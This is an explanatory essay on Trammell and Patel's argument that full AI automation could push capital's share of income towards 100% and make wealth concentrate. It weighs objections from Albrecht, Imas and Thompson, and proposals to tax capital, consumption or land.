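# Trammell and Patel's "Capital in the 22nd Century": AI, returns to capital and inequality

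## What does the essay claim, and why would AI make Piketty right?

*Capital in the 22nd Century* is an essay on artificial intelligence and economic inequality by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published on 29 December 2025. Its title plays on *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, the 2013 book in which the French economist Thomas Piketty warned that, without strong redistribution, wealth tends to concentrate from one generation to the next. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. They expect that once AI and robots can do all the work people now do, nearly all income will go to the owners of machines, buildings and firms, and ownership is much more unequal than pay.

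Trammell studies economic growth and AI. He was a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab when the research group Forethought interviewed him about this thesis. By June 2026, when Patel recorded a longer conversation with him, he was also head of economics at Epoch, a group that tracks progress in AI.

Trammell and Patel ask what Piketty's model of inequality would imply for an economy that grows by accumulating capital. They make no claim about when full automation will arrive or how long growth will last afterwards. Trammell amended the text several times in January 2026, and on the 9th he clarified that "full automation" means that capital is abundant and technology can produce every good and service, or a close substitute, without labour. People may still work under this definition, and may even earn very high wages. For most of the essay, Trammell and Patel also assume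 that property rights survive the transition and that humans, rather than AI systems, still own the capital.

### How fortunes grow faster than the economy

Piketty's model compares r, the yearly return on capital, with g, the growth rate of the economy. In *About Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2015), Piketty gives an example in which r is 5% and g is 1%. A family then has to reinvest only a fifth of its capital income for its fortune to keep pace with the economy, and it can spend the rest. If it reinvests more, its fortune grows faster than the economy. Rich families can do this more easily because they save a larger share of their income and earn higher returns. Piketty's best-known example of unequal returns is American university endowments. The largest endowments earned the highest returns between 1980 and 2010, and he attributes this to their ability to hire better managers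 and buy more kinds of investment. Wealth then gathers in fewer hands until a war, a confiscation or a spendthrift heir breaks up the fortune.

Trammell and Patel describe this as a tendency for inequality to rise indefinitely. Piketty made a milder claim in 2015, that wealth inequality settles at a finite level because random shocks to families always keep some people moving up and down. But that level is very sensitive to the gap between r and g. In his simulations, widening the gap from 2 to 3 percentage points raises the richest 1%'s share of wealth from about 20–30%, roughly the share in Europe or the United States today, to 50–60%, as in Europe before the First World War.

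Concentrated wealth makes incomes very unequal only if wealth brings in a large part of all income. Trammell and Patel observe that two private firms produce 60–80% of America's carrots, but that this adds almost nothing to income inequality because the carrot business is so small. By contrast, the owners of capital, meaning everything productive besides labour, have historically received between 20 and 40% of national income in rich countries (the capital share), and workers have received the rest (the labour share). Piketty's prediction depends on whether the capital share rises or falls when the rich accumulate capital faster.

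### Hammers, oases and the elasticity of substitution

A worker with two hands gets less use out of a third hammer than out of the first two. The extra output from one more unit of capital, its marginal product, roughly sets the return on capital, so a saver who adds to the stock of hammers slightly lowers the return on everyone else's. She also raises wages, because labor is more valuable when hammers are plentiful. If the return falls fast enough, the owners of capital earn less in total than before, and accumulation by the rich works against inequality.

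Trammell and Patel illustrate this with a desert in which a few people own all the oases. One owner who digs a new oasis earns more. If all of them dig until the desert is a swamp, the price of water falls so far that the owners earn less in total, and the people who drink it gain. They call this the "Baumol" case, after the economist William Baumol, who noted that spending shifts towards services that still need labour as everything else gets cheaper. An AI that made most things abundant but left some important tasks to humans could therefore raise labour's share of income. In the "Jevons" case, named after William Stanley Jevons, who observed that people burned more coal as they learned to use it more efficiently, robots stay useful however many there are, and their owners' share of income rises towards 100%.

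In economists' terms, capital and labour are gross complements in the Baumol case and gross substitutes in the Jevons case. The dividing line is the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how strongly producers shift between capital and labour when their relative price changes. Lawrence Summers, the former US Treasury secretary, put the question plainly in a comment on Piketty that appears in Bruegel's *The Piketty theory controversy*: with 1% more capital and nothing else changed, does the return on capital, relative to the wage, fall by more or less than 1%? It falls by 1/σ per cent. If σ stays constant and capital and labour each earn their marginal product, it follows that

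capital income ÷ labour income = c × (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

where K is the amount of capital, L the amount of labour and c a constant. The exponent is negative when σ is below 1 and positive when σ is above 1.

Suppose that capital owners initially receive a third of national income, half as much as workers, and that capital per worker then rises 100-fold while technology stays the same.

| Elasticity σ | Capital income per 1.00 of labour income | Capital share | Wage compared with before |
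|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.5% | 2.2 times |
| 0.87 | 0.25 | 20% | 4.0 times |
| 1 | 0.50 | 33% | 4.6 times |
| 2 | 5.00 | 83% | 4.0 times |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 50.00 | 98% | unchanged |

At σ = 0.5 the exponent is −1, so the ratio of capital income to labour income falls by a factor of 100. At σ = 2 the exponent is ½, so the ratio rises tenfold. Workers in the second case still earn four times what they did, although their share of income has fallen from two thirds to a sixth. Labour's share measures relative income, so it can collapse while pay rises, unless machines replace workers perfectly. Capital's share can approach 1 but never reach it. At σ = 2, capital per worker would have to rise 10,000-fold to bring that share to 98%.

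Capital per worker has grown enormously since the Industrial Revolution, but this has not driven the capital share to either extreme in the table. The usual explanation, which Trammell and Patel follow, is that inventions kept raising the amount of machinery each worker could put to use.

### Was Piketty wrong about the past?

Most estimates put σ below 1. Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020), in *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, pooled 2,419 estimates from 77 studies published between 1961 and 2017 and estimated a long-run value between 0.45 and 0.87. They stress that economists disagree on the number, and that estimates depend largely on how a study models technological change. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2019), in *Death to the Cobb-Douglas Production Function*, collected 3,186 estimates averaging 0.9 and concluded that the figure would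 be about 0.3 without publication bias and certain weaknesses of method. Trammell and Patel also cite Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval (2021), who found at the level of firms and industries that the marginal product of capital falls quickly as capital becomes more available.

Depreciation makes Piketty's argument harder to support. In *A note on Piketty and diminishing returns to capital*, Rognlie (2014) pointed out that Piketty uses income net of depreciation, which is the right measure for studying distribution, whereas nearly all published elasticities are for gross income. Subtracting depreciation makes a fall in the return proportionally larger. If a machine yields 10% a year and loses 5% of its value, the owner nets 5%. If the yield falls by a tenth, to 9%, the net return falls by a fifth, to 4%. Rognlie calculated that a net elasticity of 1.5, about what Piketty needs, requires a gross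 elasticity of roughly 2.3. Of 31 sources in an earlier literature survey, 26 gave a gross value below 1 and only one gave a value of 2 or more.

The essay also draws two arguments from economic history. First, inventors have mostly looked for ways to save labour. If machines could already stand in for people, inventors would have concentrated on improving the machines, because in an economy with a hundred workers and a thousand equivalent robots, making the robots 1% more efficient is worth ten times as much as doing the same for the workers. Second, growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady for centuries. If σ had been above 1, capital could have kept growing by reproducing itself, as when factories build factories, and each technical improvement could have permanently sped up that growth. Trammell added a personal reservation about the second argument on 8 January 2026. He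 can imagine a process in which new kinds of goods hold back the acceleration even when capital drives growth, though he knows of no one else who has modelled it and doubts that it would last.

An episode in Britain and France seems to contradict the view that capital and labour are complements. In the middle of the twentieth century, both countries had less capital relative to output than they had earlier or have now. If capital and labour are complements, scarce capital should have taken a larger share of income, but its share dipped. Trammell and Patel suggest several explanations. The wars may have destroyed so many machines that each worker could absorb new ones for years before returns began to fall. Governments regulated capital unusually heavily in that period, and consumers may have moved towards goods that use less of it. These are reasonable guesses, but the authors test none of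 them.

Trammell and Patel are also wrong to call this episode Piketty's only evidence. According to Rognlie, Piketty's main support came from eight rich countries between 1970 and 2010, where the value of capital relative to income and the capital share rose together. On its own, that pattern would imply a σ of about 1.5, but Rognlie traced it to housing. Housing wealth in the eight countries grew by an average of 186% of a year's income, and all other capital by 44%. Housing's share of net income rose by 3.4 percentage points, while the share of all other capital fell by 1.9. When land prices rise, the rent land earns rises with them whatever σ is, so the joint rise is little evidence of whether machines can replace workers. Trammell and Patel cite Rognlie as having settled the British and French puzzle over the whole century. His finding is strong evidence against a high σ, but it covers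 a different set of countries and years.

AI might vindicate the textbook version of Piketty's theory, but he has largely disowned that version and was never firmly committed to a high elasticity. In his 2015 article he accepted that the textbook model can explain the joint rise only with an elasticity (σ) somewhat above 1, but wrote that this was "not my favored interpretation of the evidence". He preferred an explanation based on property prices, energy and shifts in bargaining power, though he allowed that robots might matter later. In remarks that Equitable Growth's *Afternoon Must-Read* reprinted the same year, he said that he did not believe in the basic neoclassical model at all and used it to answer economists who did. He thought weaker unions and globalisation were more plausible causes. Piketty (2025), in *Capital in the 21st Century, Ten Years Later*, moved further from the textbook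 model. He now emphasises a long movement towards equality since the late eighteenth century and holds that politics and institutions determine inequality far more than technology does.

### Why AI could push the elasticity above 1

All the measurements of σ come from economies in which production needed people at some stage. In the June 2026 conversation, Trammell told Patel that, in a sense, nobody has yet automated any product completely. A factory may run with few workers, but workers built its machines and dug up the materials. Across the whole supply chain, capital receives only about half of the income from making computers and electronics in the United States, and that share has been very stable. We would expect low estimates of σ in such an economy, but they are poor guides to one where robots build, repair and supply other robots.

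Trammell and Patel spend little time on whether that economy will come. Their main reason for expecting it is that firms have a lasting commercial motive to remove the labour bottleneck. If the economy keeps growing and labour keeps some minimum share of it, wages must keep growing too, so a machine that can fully replace a worker will at some point cost less than the worker, even if it is very expensive to develop. Labour's share need not fall to zero as a result, since customers may want some services from a human being.

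The same reasoning explains why Trammell and Patel insist that Piketty was wrong about the past. If σ had always been above 1, AI would only continue an old trend. If it has been nearer 0.5, accumulation by the rich has so far been partly self-correcting, and full automation would end that correction.

### Who owns what

The consequences depend on who owns the capital at the time. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put the American coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. (They first gave 0.83 for wealth, but Trammell replaced that figure on 6 January 2026 after the bank UBS took the report behind it offline.) About a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own.

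If everyone's wealth consisted of shares in one fund that held all the country's capital, a capital share of 1 would mean that income was distributed exactly as wealth is, and the Gini coefficient for income would rise from 0.42 to about 0.75. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. But people own different kinds of capital, and fewer of them own the kinds that full automation favours. In 2023 the wealthiest 1% of Americans held 54% of the public shares owned by households, the next 9% held 39%, the next 40% held 6%, and the bottom half held 1%. Those figures give a Gini coefficient of 0.9 even if holdings are equal within each group. Inequality within the groups can only raise the coefficient, so 0.9 is a minimum, though Trammell and Patel hesitate to call it one. As of 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares at all. Even fewer people own stakes in private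 start-ups, which Trammell and Patel expect to gain most.

Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and Trammell and Patel regard a cheap house as almost the worst asset to hold through a leap in automation. It contributes nothing to making chips, robots or energy, and the very rich will not bid for it as they might for a famous beach. The land itself is also worth little. The median American house costs about $411,000, enough to buy more than 400 acres of Montana pasture at about $920 an acre. A buyer is therefore paying mostly for the building, which wears out, or for being near other people and their jobs.

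A house would still give its owner somewhere to live, whatever happens to wages. But if Trammell and Patel are right, it would give the owner little share in the growth of an automated economy. They assert that living near other people will lose its value, but they don't demonstrate it. Their forecast would also reverse the recent trend. In the eight countries Rognlie studied, housing was the form of capital whose share of income grew, largely because residential land became more expensive.

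## Will labour's share of income really fall towards zero?

Trammell and Patel expect capital's share of income to approach 100% once machines can do all human work. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) replies that this is a much stronger claim than saying the share will rise. He finds it plausible that AI will make machines easier to substitute for workers, and that capital's share could then rise from 30% to 40% or even 70%. But he argues that it can reach 100% only if machines are perfect substitutes for people in every task, or if capital grows without bound while workers still earn something.

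If a robot is a perfect substitute for one person, that person's wage falls only to the cost of renting the robot, and labour's share shrinks only as robots come to outnumber people. Perfect substitution therefore needs capital to keep growing, as the other route does. That makes it less of a separate route than Albrecht suggests when he writes that labour would then be worthless however much capital exists.

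### The 33% hurdle

Albrecht compares what firms will pay to use one more machine with what savers require to fund it. Firms will pay less as the number of machines grows. Savers want 3–5% a year for waiting to spend their money, plus enough to cover the machine's loss of value. Capital stops accumulating when the two amounts are equal.

In Albrecht's Scenario A, which describes the past, capital and labour are complements, the return on capital falls quickly, and capital's share settles at 30–40%. In Scenario B, machines replace workers more easily and accumulation goes on for longer but still stops, with capital's share at perhaps 50–70%. In Scenario C, the return stays above what savers require no matter how much capital exists, so labour's share tends to zero. Albrecht objects that Trammell and Patel go straight from easy substitution to Scenario C. An elasticity of substitution above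 1 keeps the return from falling to zero, but it may still fall below what savers require.

He also thinks that rapid progress in AI raises the return savers need, because each new model makes the last one obsolete. Physical wear might take 5% a year off the value of an AI chip, and obsolescence another 20–30%. If capital depreciates by 30% a year and savers discount the future by 3% a year, capital would have to return more than 33% a year for ever, however much of it had accumulated.

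That hurdle is too high if obsolescence comes from cheaper new machines. An old robot does as much work as before when a new model halves its resale value. Albrecht's own footnote on rental prices separates physical wear from falling prices, and his formula gives a different picture. Suppose that a robot costs $100, that 5% of robots wear out each year, that savers want 3%, and that the price of an identical new robot falls by 25% a year. In the first year the owner must earn

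3% of $100 + 5% of $75 + ($100 − $75) = $31.75

A year later, the same robot costs $75 and its buyer needs it to earn only about $24. After ten years, the price is below $6 and the required earnings are below $2. The value of one robot's work can therefore fall by more than nine tenths and savers will still buy more robots. Someone who spends $100 every year buys a third more robots each time, while only 5% of the stock wears out. This kind of obsolescence happens because machine services are getting cheap, and it doesn't stop the stock of them from growing.

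AI chips haven't always lost value as Albrecht expected, either. Patel pointed out in June 2026 that an Nvidia H100 chip cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, although much better chips had since come out. He thinks smarter models have made each hour of computing more valuable. The H100 is only one product, but it is the sort of equipment that Albrecht thought could plausibly lose 30% of its value a year.

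Albrecht's point about land is harder to answer. If robots need something whose supply is fixed, such as land, the return on robots could fall below whatever investors require. But the income would then go to landowners, and Trammell and Patel count land as capital. Workers would gain only if the scarce input were people themselves.

A growing stock of machines also doesn't guarantee its owners a growing income. Patel noted that the number of transistors in the world has risen at least a trillionfold, while the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen, according to the economist Chad Jones. Trammell's pessimistic version of Moore's law is that the value of computation halves every 18 months. If the value of everything machines make fell in the same way, people might spend most of their money on each other's labour.

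### Do people want people?

The technology writer Ben Thompson expects something like this in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*. He thinks people will keep wanting human podcasters, art and lovers, and that nobody will impress a partner with flawless gifts from a robot. He also accuses Trammell and Patel of being selective about human nature. They assume that people whose material needs are met will still envy those who have more. If envy survives, he argues, so will the desire for other people's company and work, and that desire will create jobs.

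Thompson also relies on history. In 1810, 81% of Americans worked in agriculture. Two centuries later only 1% did, and people had moved into jobs that nobody in 1810 could have imagined. This is weak evidence about full automation, because the people who left farming took jobs that machines couldn't yet do.

The economist Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, gives the argument a firmer basis. He describes a "relational sector", where human involvement is part of a product's value, and includes teaching, nursing, therapy and hospitality as well as art. As machines make ordinary goods cheap, people become richer in real terms and want different things. Imas cites Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri (2021), who attribute more than 75% of past shifts between sectors to rising incomes and about a quarter to changing prices. In 2022, the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3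 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the gap was much larger for restaurants, entertainment and education.

Imas doesn't claim that labour's share will rise, or even that it will hold steady. He claims that it will remain substantial.

His most direct evidence about AI comes from an experiment with Graelin Mandel, in which people bid real money for physical art prints. Different groups saw different descriptions. Some learned that a person had made the print and others that AI had, and some learned that it was the only copy while others learned that there were 500. Being the only copy raised the value of the human-made print by 44% and that of the AI-made print by 21%. Imas's explanation is that people regard anything made by AI as reproducible, whatever they hear about the number of copies. (He later told Patel that the number of copies made no difference for AI prints, which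 doesn't match the 21% in his essay.)

The experiment shows that human authorship and rarity are worth more together, but not that people will pay for human work in general. In an earlier experiment by Imas and Kristof Madarász, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product once they learned that randomly chosen others could not have it. The product was the same, so the premium came from exclusion alone. Owners of beaches and old masters can also sell exclusivity.

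Other experiments have found no premium for human work. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) ran a small market in computer games with 1,025 participants. Some participants designed games with the help of an AI coding agent, and an AI designed other games alone. In the first of three studies, players would pay an average of 47 cents for a game the AI had designed and 37 cents for one a person had designed. Professional creatives also did worse than the AI. Across the studies, players who didn't know who had designed the games offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's, and players who did know offered 6.0 cents more. The gap between those two figures is well within chance. Telling players that their money would go to the human designer made no difference either.

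In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson found that their 654 participants rated a short story lower when it was labelled as written by AI, but the label did not reduce how much money and effort they were willing to give up to finish it.

These results are compatible with Imas's if people pay the premium for things that seem unique or personal. A computer game is easy to copy, and its players never meet the designer. Conlon and Schwardmann doubt that their findings extend to superstar markets such as music and books. None of these experiments tested face-to-face services, where Imas expects many of the lasting jobs to be.

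### How a mild taste for human work could be enough

Trammell took the objection from demand seriously enough to build the best case for it himself. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), he imagines people who get satisfaction from two things, machine-made goods K and human services L:

u = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

These people don't care much about human services. Machine goods alone can bring them up to 10 units of satisfaction, and human services can add at most 1. But the supply of people is fixed, while machines can multiply. Prices follow marginal utility, the extra satisfaction from one more unit, because otherwise buyers would gain by switching from one good to the other. One more unit of machine goods is worth 10e^−K and one more unit of human services is worth e^−L. Multiplying each by its quantity gives total spending, so

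labour's share = Le^−L ÷ (Le^−L + 10Ke^−K)

With L fixed at 1, the results are as follows.

| Machine goods (K) | Labour's share of spending | Machine goods that one unit of labour can buy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0.1 |
| 5 | 52% | 5.5 |
| 10 | 99% | 810 |

When K reaches 10, another machine-made good is worth almost nothing to anyone, and people spend nearly all their income on human services, even though robots can do everything else. Labour is also a luxury here. When K is 5, someone with less than about 38% of the average budget buys only machine-made goods, while someone extremely rich spends about five sixths of their budget on human services.

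Trammell thinks standard growth models obscure this possibility. They usually treat all output as a single good that people can either consume or turn into machines, and they assume that rich and poor divide their spending in the same way. If robots can build robots but concerts still need musicians, machines may become very cheap relative to concerts. The need for labour could then limit consumption without limiting the growth of capital.

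### Why Trammell still expects a low share

His first doubt about this model is that labour is the only scarce thing in it. Natural resources, beaches, historical artefacts, patented goods and cleared flight paths for private jets are also in limited supply. Mining makes up 1.2% of American GDP. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1%, and wages in that sector come to less than 0.6%. If scarcity will determine who gets the income, it isn't obvious that musicians will do better than mine owners.

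Contests such as wars and lawsuits can also absorb machines without limit, because each side wants to outmatch the other. If only each side's share of the total matters, doubling the number of machines at most halves their price, so spending on them doesn't fall. That alone would keep labour's share of income below 100% but wouldn't push it to zero. Military spending could push it lower if the larger force nearly always won, because an extra weapon would then keep its value however many there were. Legal spending could instead fall as machines multiplied if, past some point, the evidence decided the case.

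Some people may always want more capital. Trammell gives the example of a utilitarian who can turn capital into happy artificial minds and who values the millionth as much as the first. One such person, saving for long enough, could in principle bring capital's share of income to 1. Patel raised a similar case with Imas, that of industrialists who want to expand for ever. Imas thinks that such people usually want admiration, and that they die. But he conceded that he had no reply if wealth were concentrated enough for a few exceptions to dominate the economy.

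Time is a further limit. Suppose that L is now the fraction of their day that people spend on human services, and that N measures the quality of the machine-made alternatives:

u = (1 − L)N(1 − e^−K) + L

An hour spent with a human performer leaves an hour less for everything else. Once N(1 − e^−K) is greater than 1, people are best off spending no time on human services, even free ones. Trammell compares this to a driverless taxi so much better than an ordinary one that a rich customer wouldn't take the ordinary one even if it were free. The argument is convincing for entertainment but less so for a friend or a therapist, because the model assumes that a machine's company can improve without limit.

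New products matter most to Trammell's case. He imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000 who see that people can have only so many horses, yurts and cheeses, whereas a song always needs a singer. They predict that singers will eventually receive all income. A thousand years later, singers still receive almost none, because people invented cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace. Coca-Cola Original is another example. Its maker can limit supply to whatever is most profitable, but the drink's share of American soda sales has fallen from over 50% in 1940 to under 20%, as other companies kept inventing new drinks.

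To add invention to the model, Trammell lets the most satisfaction that machine goods can provide, N, rise over time:

u = N(1 − e^−K/N) + (1 − e^−L)

Suppose that N and K are both 10 and L is 1, so that labour's share is 9%. If K rises to 100 but nobody invents anything, so that N stays at 10, labour's share rises to 99%. If N also rises to 100, labour's share falls to 1%. With the same preferences and the same number of robots, labour's share can therefore rise or fall, depending on whether invention keeps up with production. Trammell expects it to keep up, because intelligent machines would also do the inventing.

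Imas replies that singers are the wrong comparison. Education, care, hospitality and similar services already employ nearly 50 million Americans. He told Patel that machines may take over a doctor's paperwork while patients still pay for a human to deliver the diagnosis and offer support. He also thinks the decline of craftsmen proves little. Cheap factory goods replaced handmade ones when most households could barely afford the basics, and richer households may return to handmade things. He observes that billionaires already spend heavily on them.

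Trammell answered in a comment under Imas's essay that the rich have spent more on human services since the Dark Ages, and that society has since become hundreds of times richer without spending a noticeable share of its income on performers. Billionaires' spending today reflects what is currently available to buy.

Trammell makes the stronger case about performers, but they are only a small part of what Imas means. The figure of 50 million doesn't settle the matter either, because it counts everyone in those occupations, including people whom customers would happily replace with a good enough machine. Imas admits that nobody has the data to tell relational jobs from the rest, and he wants surveys of what people would pay to keep a human in each task. He also accepts that labour's share would go to zero if the range of machine-made products grew fast enough and the range of human services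 didn't. But the range of human services does grow. Thompson and Patel, for example, both make a living from podcasts, which barely existed thirty years ago.

Trammell concludes that people's preference for work done by humans will probably slow the fall in labour's share but not reverse it. He allows that the share might settle at a low level, say below 5%, or a few star entertainers might earn most of what remains. In either case, typical wages would be a very small part of national income.

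### Wages, and what the data show so far

A tiny share of income doesn't have to mean low pay. In the example where N and K both rise from 10 to 100, labour's share falls from 9% to 1%, but a unit of labour buys as many machine goods as before, from a better range. Trammell thinks the simplest models point to rising wages, because people keep their abilities and can trade with an economy full of robots. He says Italians earn more than they would if they were the only people in the world. But he doesn't rule out wages falling to zero, for instance if spending time on human services meant giving up something much better.

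American data show no effect of AI on labour's share yet. The economist Joel Prakken, in Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026), reports that the share in private business outside farming fell from 69% to 61% between 2000 and 2022. It did not fall further between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and the first quarter of 2026. Prakken excludes sales taxes and customs duties, which go to neither workers nor owners. The official productivity statistics include them, so the recent surge in customs duties makes labour's share look smaller there. The earlier decline is also disputed, and Imas told Patel about research that finds no fall once the accounting rules are held constant.

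Albrecht's Scenario A would produce a steady labour share, but Trammell and Patel would also expect one while supply chains still need people. A better early sign would be a rise in capital's share across the whole supply chain for computers and electronics. That share is still only about half, and it would have to approach 100% before anyone could say that capital was producing these goods alone.

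Even that would not show how fast capital could reproduce itself. In Trammell's model, this depends on how many robots one robot can build in a year if it does nothing else, and on how quickly robots wear out. Neither Trammell nor Albrecht estimates the first number, although Albrecht's scenarios B and C differ mainly in how productive capital remains once it is abundant.

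## Would wealth keep concentrating, and could taxes stop it?

If capital does end up with nearly all income, Trammell and Patel think income inequality would keep rising, because of the gaps in saving and returns that Piketty described. If everyone saved the same fraction of their income, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and suffered no shocks to their wealth, they would expect inequality to settle at a very high level, with a Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.95.

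Two hypothetical fortunes start at the same size. One earns 20% a year and its owner saves 80% of that, so it grows by 16%. The other earns 15% and its owner saves half, so it grows by 7.5%. The ratio between them rises by about 7.9% a year (1.16 ÷ 1.075) and doubles roughly every nine years. After a century, one fortune is about 2,000 times as large as the other. Saving matters more than returns in this example, because the ratio would double every 13 years if both fortunes earned 20%, but only about every 20 years if both owners saved 80%.

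After full automation, wealth would keep concentrating as long as some people kept saving more than others, whatever their reasons. Falling returns would no longer slow the growth of their wealth.

### What limits fortunes today

New entrepreneurs now displace some of the old rich. Founders and early employees own much of a young firm while it grows fastest, so some of the biggest new fortunes go to people who weren't already major investors. Trammell and Patel expect this to stop when AI systems start the new companies, because those systems will already have owners.

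Wages also let each generation build its own savings while young and live on them in old age. Without significant wages, people would have to wait for their parents' money, and might become many times richer in their last two or three decades than at any earlier age. An heir who squandered a fortune could never earn it back, so families would have good reason to put wealth into trusts that stop their descendants from spending it. Charitable foundations could also keep growing. American law requires them to spend at least 5% of their assets a year, which would hardly slow their growth if returns were several times higher.

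The same problem arises between countries. For about 75 years the poorest countries have, on average, grown faster than the richest, because they could import machines and methods that made their under-used labour more productive. If machines can run without workers, this advantage disappears, and countries' relative incomes stay roughly in proportion to the capital they started with. Oil has helped the Gulf states attract data centres, but natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries (about half in South Africa).

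In June 2026, in a conversation that Patel published as *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Trammell advised poor countries to prioritize buying a stake in the global economy, since even small savings would grow a lot if returns are very high. He also recommended retraining workers in case AI advances slowly. Imas was more hopeful that poor countries could skip a stage of development, as Nigeria did with mobile banking, especially if freely available AI models stay only months behind the best. Access to good models would help, but a country would still need the machines to use them.

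### Can ordinary savers buy the AI firms?

Much economic growth comes from small firms that expand very quickly, and the public can't buy shares in them while they are private. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%, and they call this the privatisation of returns. The usual explanation is that companies depend more than they used to on technology and other intangible assets. Outsiders find these hard to value, and a firm that explains its technology to the public gives some of it away. Extreme inequality could keep more firms private, because if a few people owned nearly everything, firms would gain little from listing on the stock market to reach everyone else's savings.

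In December 2025, Trammell and Patel complained that Americans still had no direct way to put retirement savings into Elon Musk's company xAI. Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI early in 2026 and went public in June. Gizmodo's *SpaceX Hits Wall Street With the Biggest IPO in History* calls the listing one of the public's first chances to invest in a major AI company outside the established technology giants.

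Public access was limited, however. SpaceX raised $75 billion and set aside 20% of the offering for small investors, according to Mealha (2026) in *SpaceX makes its Nasdaq debut after the largest public offering in history*. Barchart's *SpaceX Shares Open 11% Higher After Record $75 Billion IPO* reports that small investors had asked for more than $100 billion of shares, and many received only part of their order. Only 3–4% of the company's shares were available for trading. Savers with index funds also had to wait. A new rule allowed SpaceX to enter the Nasdaq-100 index within a month, but the S&P 500 kept its 12-month waiting period.

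In November, Anthropic priced its own offering of 980 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). That valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in a private funding round in May, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). Its valuation therefore rose by roughly half a trillion dollars in the six months before the public could buy shares, and the offering covered only about 5% of the company.

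Trammell had already softened his position in June. He told Patel that private firms made up "well under 20%" of the total market value of American companies, excluding the smallest. He expected Anthropic and OpenAI to go public before long, and guessed that it would become easier to invest in the whole economy. The 2026 listings support his view, but they also support the narrower complaint that insiders get most of the early growth. Even if every saver could earn the same return, though, differences in saving would make wealth more unequal.

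### Taxing capital that can leave

Trammell and Patel mainly propose Piketty's remedy, a steeply progressive tax on capital with strong international coordination. They argue that full automation should make redistribution easier in one respect, because governments will no longer need to reward hard work and enterprise.

But the tax would slow growth. In today's economy, lower saving eventually reduces the level of output but not its long-run growth rate, which depends on technology. If capital alone drove the economy, lower saving would reduce the growth rate too. Suppose such an economy earns 20% on its capital and saves 80% of that, so it grows by 16% a year. If a tax takes a quarter of capital income and the recipients of the revenue spend it all, growth falls to 12%. After 50 years, the economy is about a sixth of the size it would have been without the tax.

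Trammell and Patel accept this slower growth. But the economist Tom Holden, whom Tyler Cowen quotes in Marginal Revolution's *Taxation in a strong AI world* (2026), concludes that capital taxes become less desirable as labour's share falls. Yet even the slower economy in the example is nearly 300 times its original size after 50 years. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Dos Capital* that a very small tax could support everyone in such a world. A large one is necessary only to limit inequality.

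Automation would also make the tax easier to escape. Suppose an investor has equal capital in two countries, and one of them raises its tax. The investor keeps the existing factories but builds all new ones in the other country. The low-tax country would then have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about a decade at a return of 5%, or in less than a year at a return of 100%. Faster depreciation speeds up the move because old equipment needs replacing sooner. Robot factories also don't need a skilled local workforce, and some might operate in international waters or in space, outside any country's jurisdiction.

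Large countries can now put pressure on tax havens with little harm to themselves. A 2010 American law ended Swiss banking secrecy by threatening a 30% tax on payments to banks that didn't report their American customers. But if growth depends on capital alone, a haven that attracts enough of it might outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Trammell and Patel hope that AI will make international agreements easier to monitor and enforce, though they call this hope tenuous. Mowshowitz is less worried about flight from a worldwide tax. He says governments already know how to impose capital controls and powerful countries can coerce weaker ones, though he doubts that those in power would want to.

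Albrecht objects that even a perfectly coordinated tax could fail, because people can avoid it by not saving. If savers insist on a fixed after-tax return, the capital stock shrinks until the pre-tax return is high enough to provide it. Workers then have fewer machines to work with, so their wages fall. In his model, a small tax eventually lowers total wages by about as much as it raises in revenue, so giving workers all the revenue would leave them roughly where they started. A large tax would leave them worse off even after they received the revenue.

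This is a serious objection for the decades when wages are still a large part of national income, which Albrecht mainly has in mind. But he also says that capital taxes would fail once labour's share approaches zero, and that doesn't follow. If workers receive 1% of national income, they can't bear the cost of a tax that raises 10% of it, because the revenue would be ten times their total wages. Capital wouldn't have to shrink either, because in his Scenario C the return on capital always exceeds what savers demand. A moderate tax could take part of that excess and still leave people willing to save. The owners would pay the tax, and it would affect everyone else through slower growth.

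### Taxing consumption or land

Holden would tax consumption instead. Albrecht credits the economist Basil Halperin with the point that governments could still tax consumption, or something in fixed supply such as land, once wages had disappeared.

Unlike a tax on capital income, a consumption tax doesn't reduce the return on saving. Suppose someone can spend $100 now or, at a return of 20%, $120 next year. If a tax takes half of all spending, they can consume $50 now or $60 next year, so waiting still earns 20%. If the tax takes half of all capital income instead, the choice is between $100 and $110, and waiting earns only 10%. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, show that in an economy without labour, a constant consumption tax works like a one-off levy on the wealth people start with. If the rate were high enough and the government shared out the revenue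 equally, everyone could consume nearly the same amount. Korinek and Lockwood would tax the ordinary return on capital only if evasion or other practical problems kept the consumption tax too low.

Trammell accepted the efficiency argument in an amendment to the essay on 3 January 2026. He agreed that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid out in equal sums, would discourage neither saving nor spending in an economy that runs on capital alone. But a few people could still end up owning all the capital. Anyone who objects to this for political reasons needs a tax that takes a larger proportion of larger fortunes over time. The essay also warns that if governments can't commit to a steady rate, the rich will delay their spending until taxes are low.

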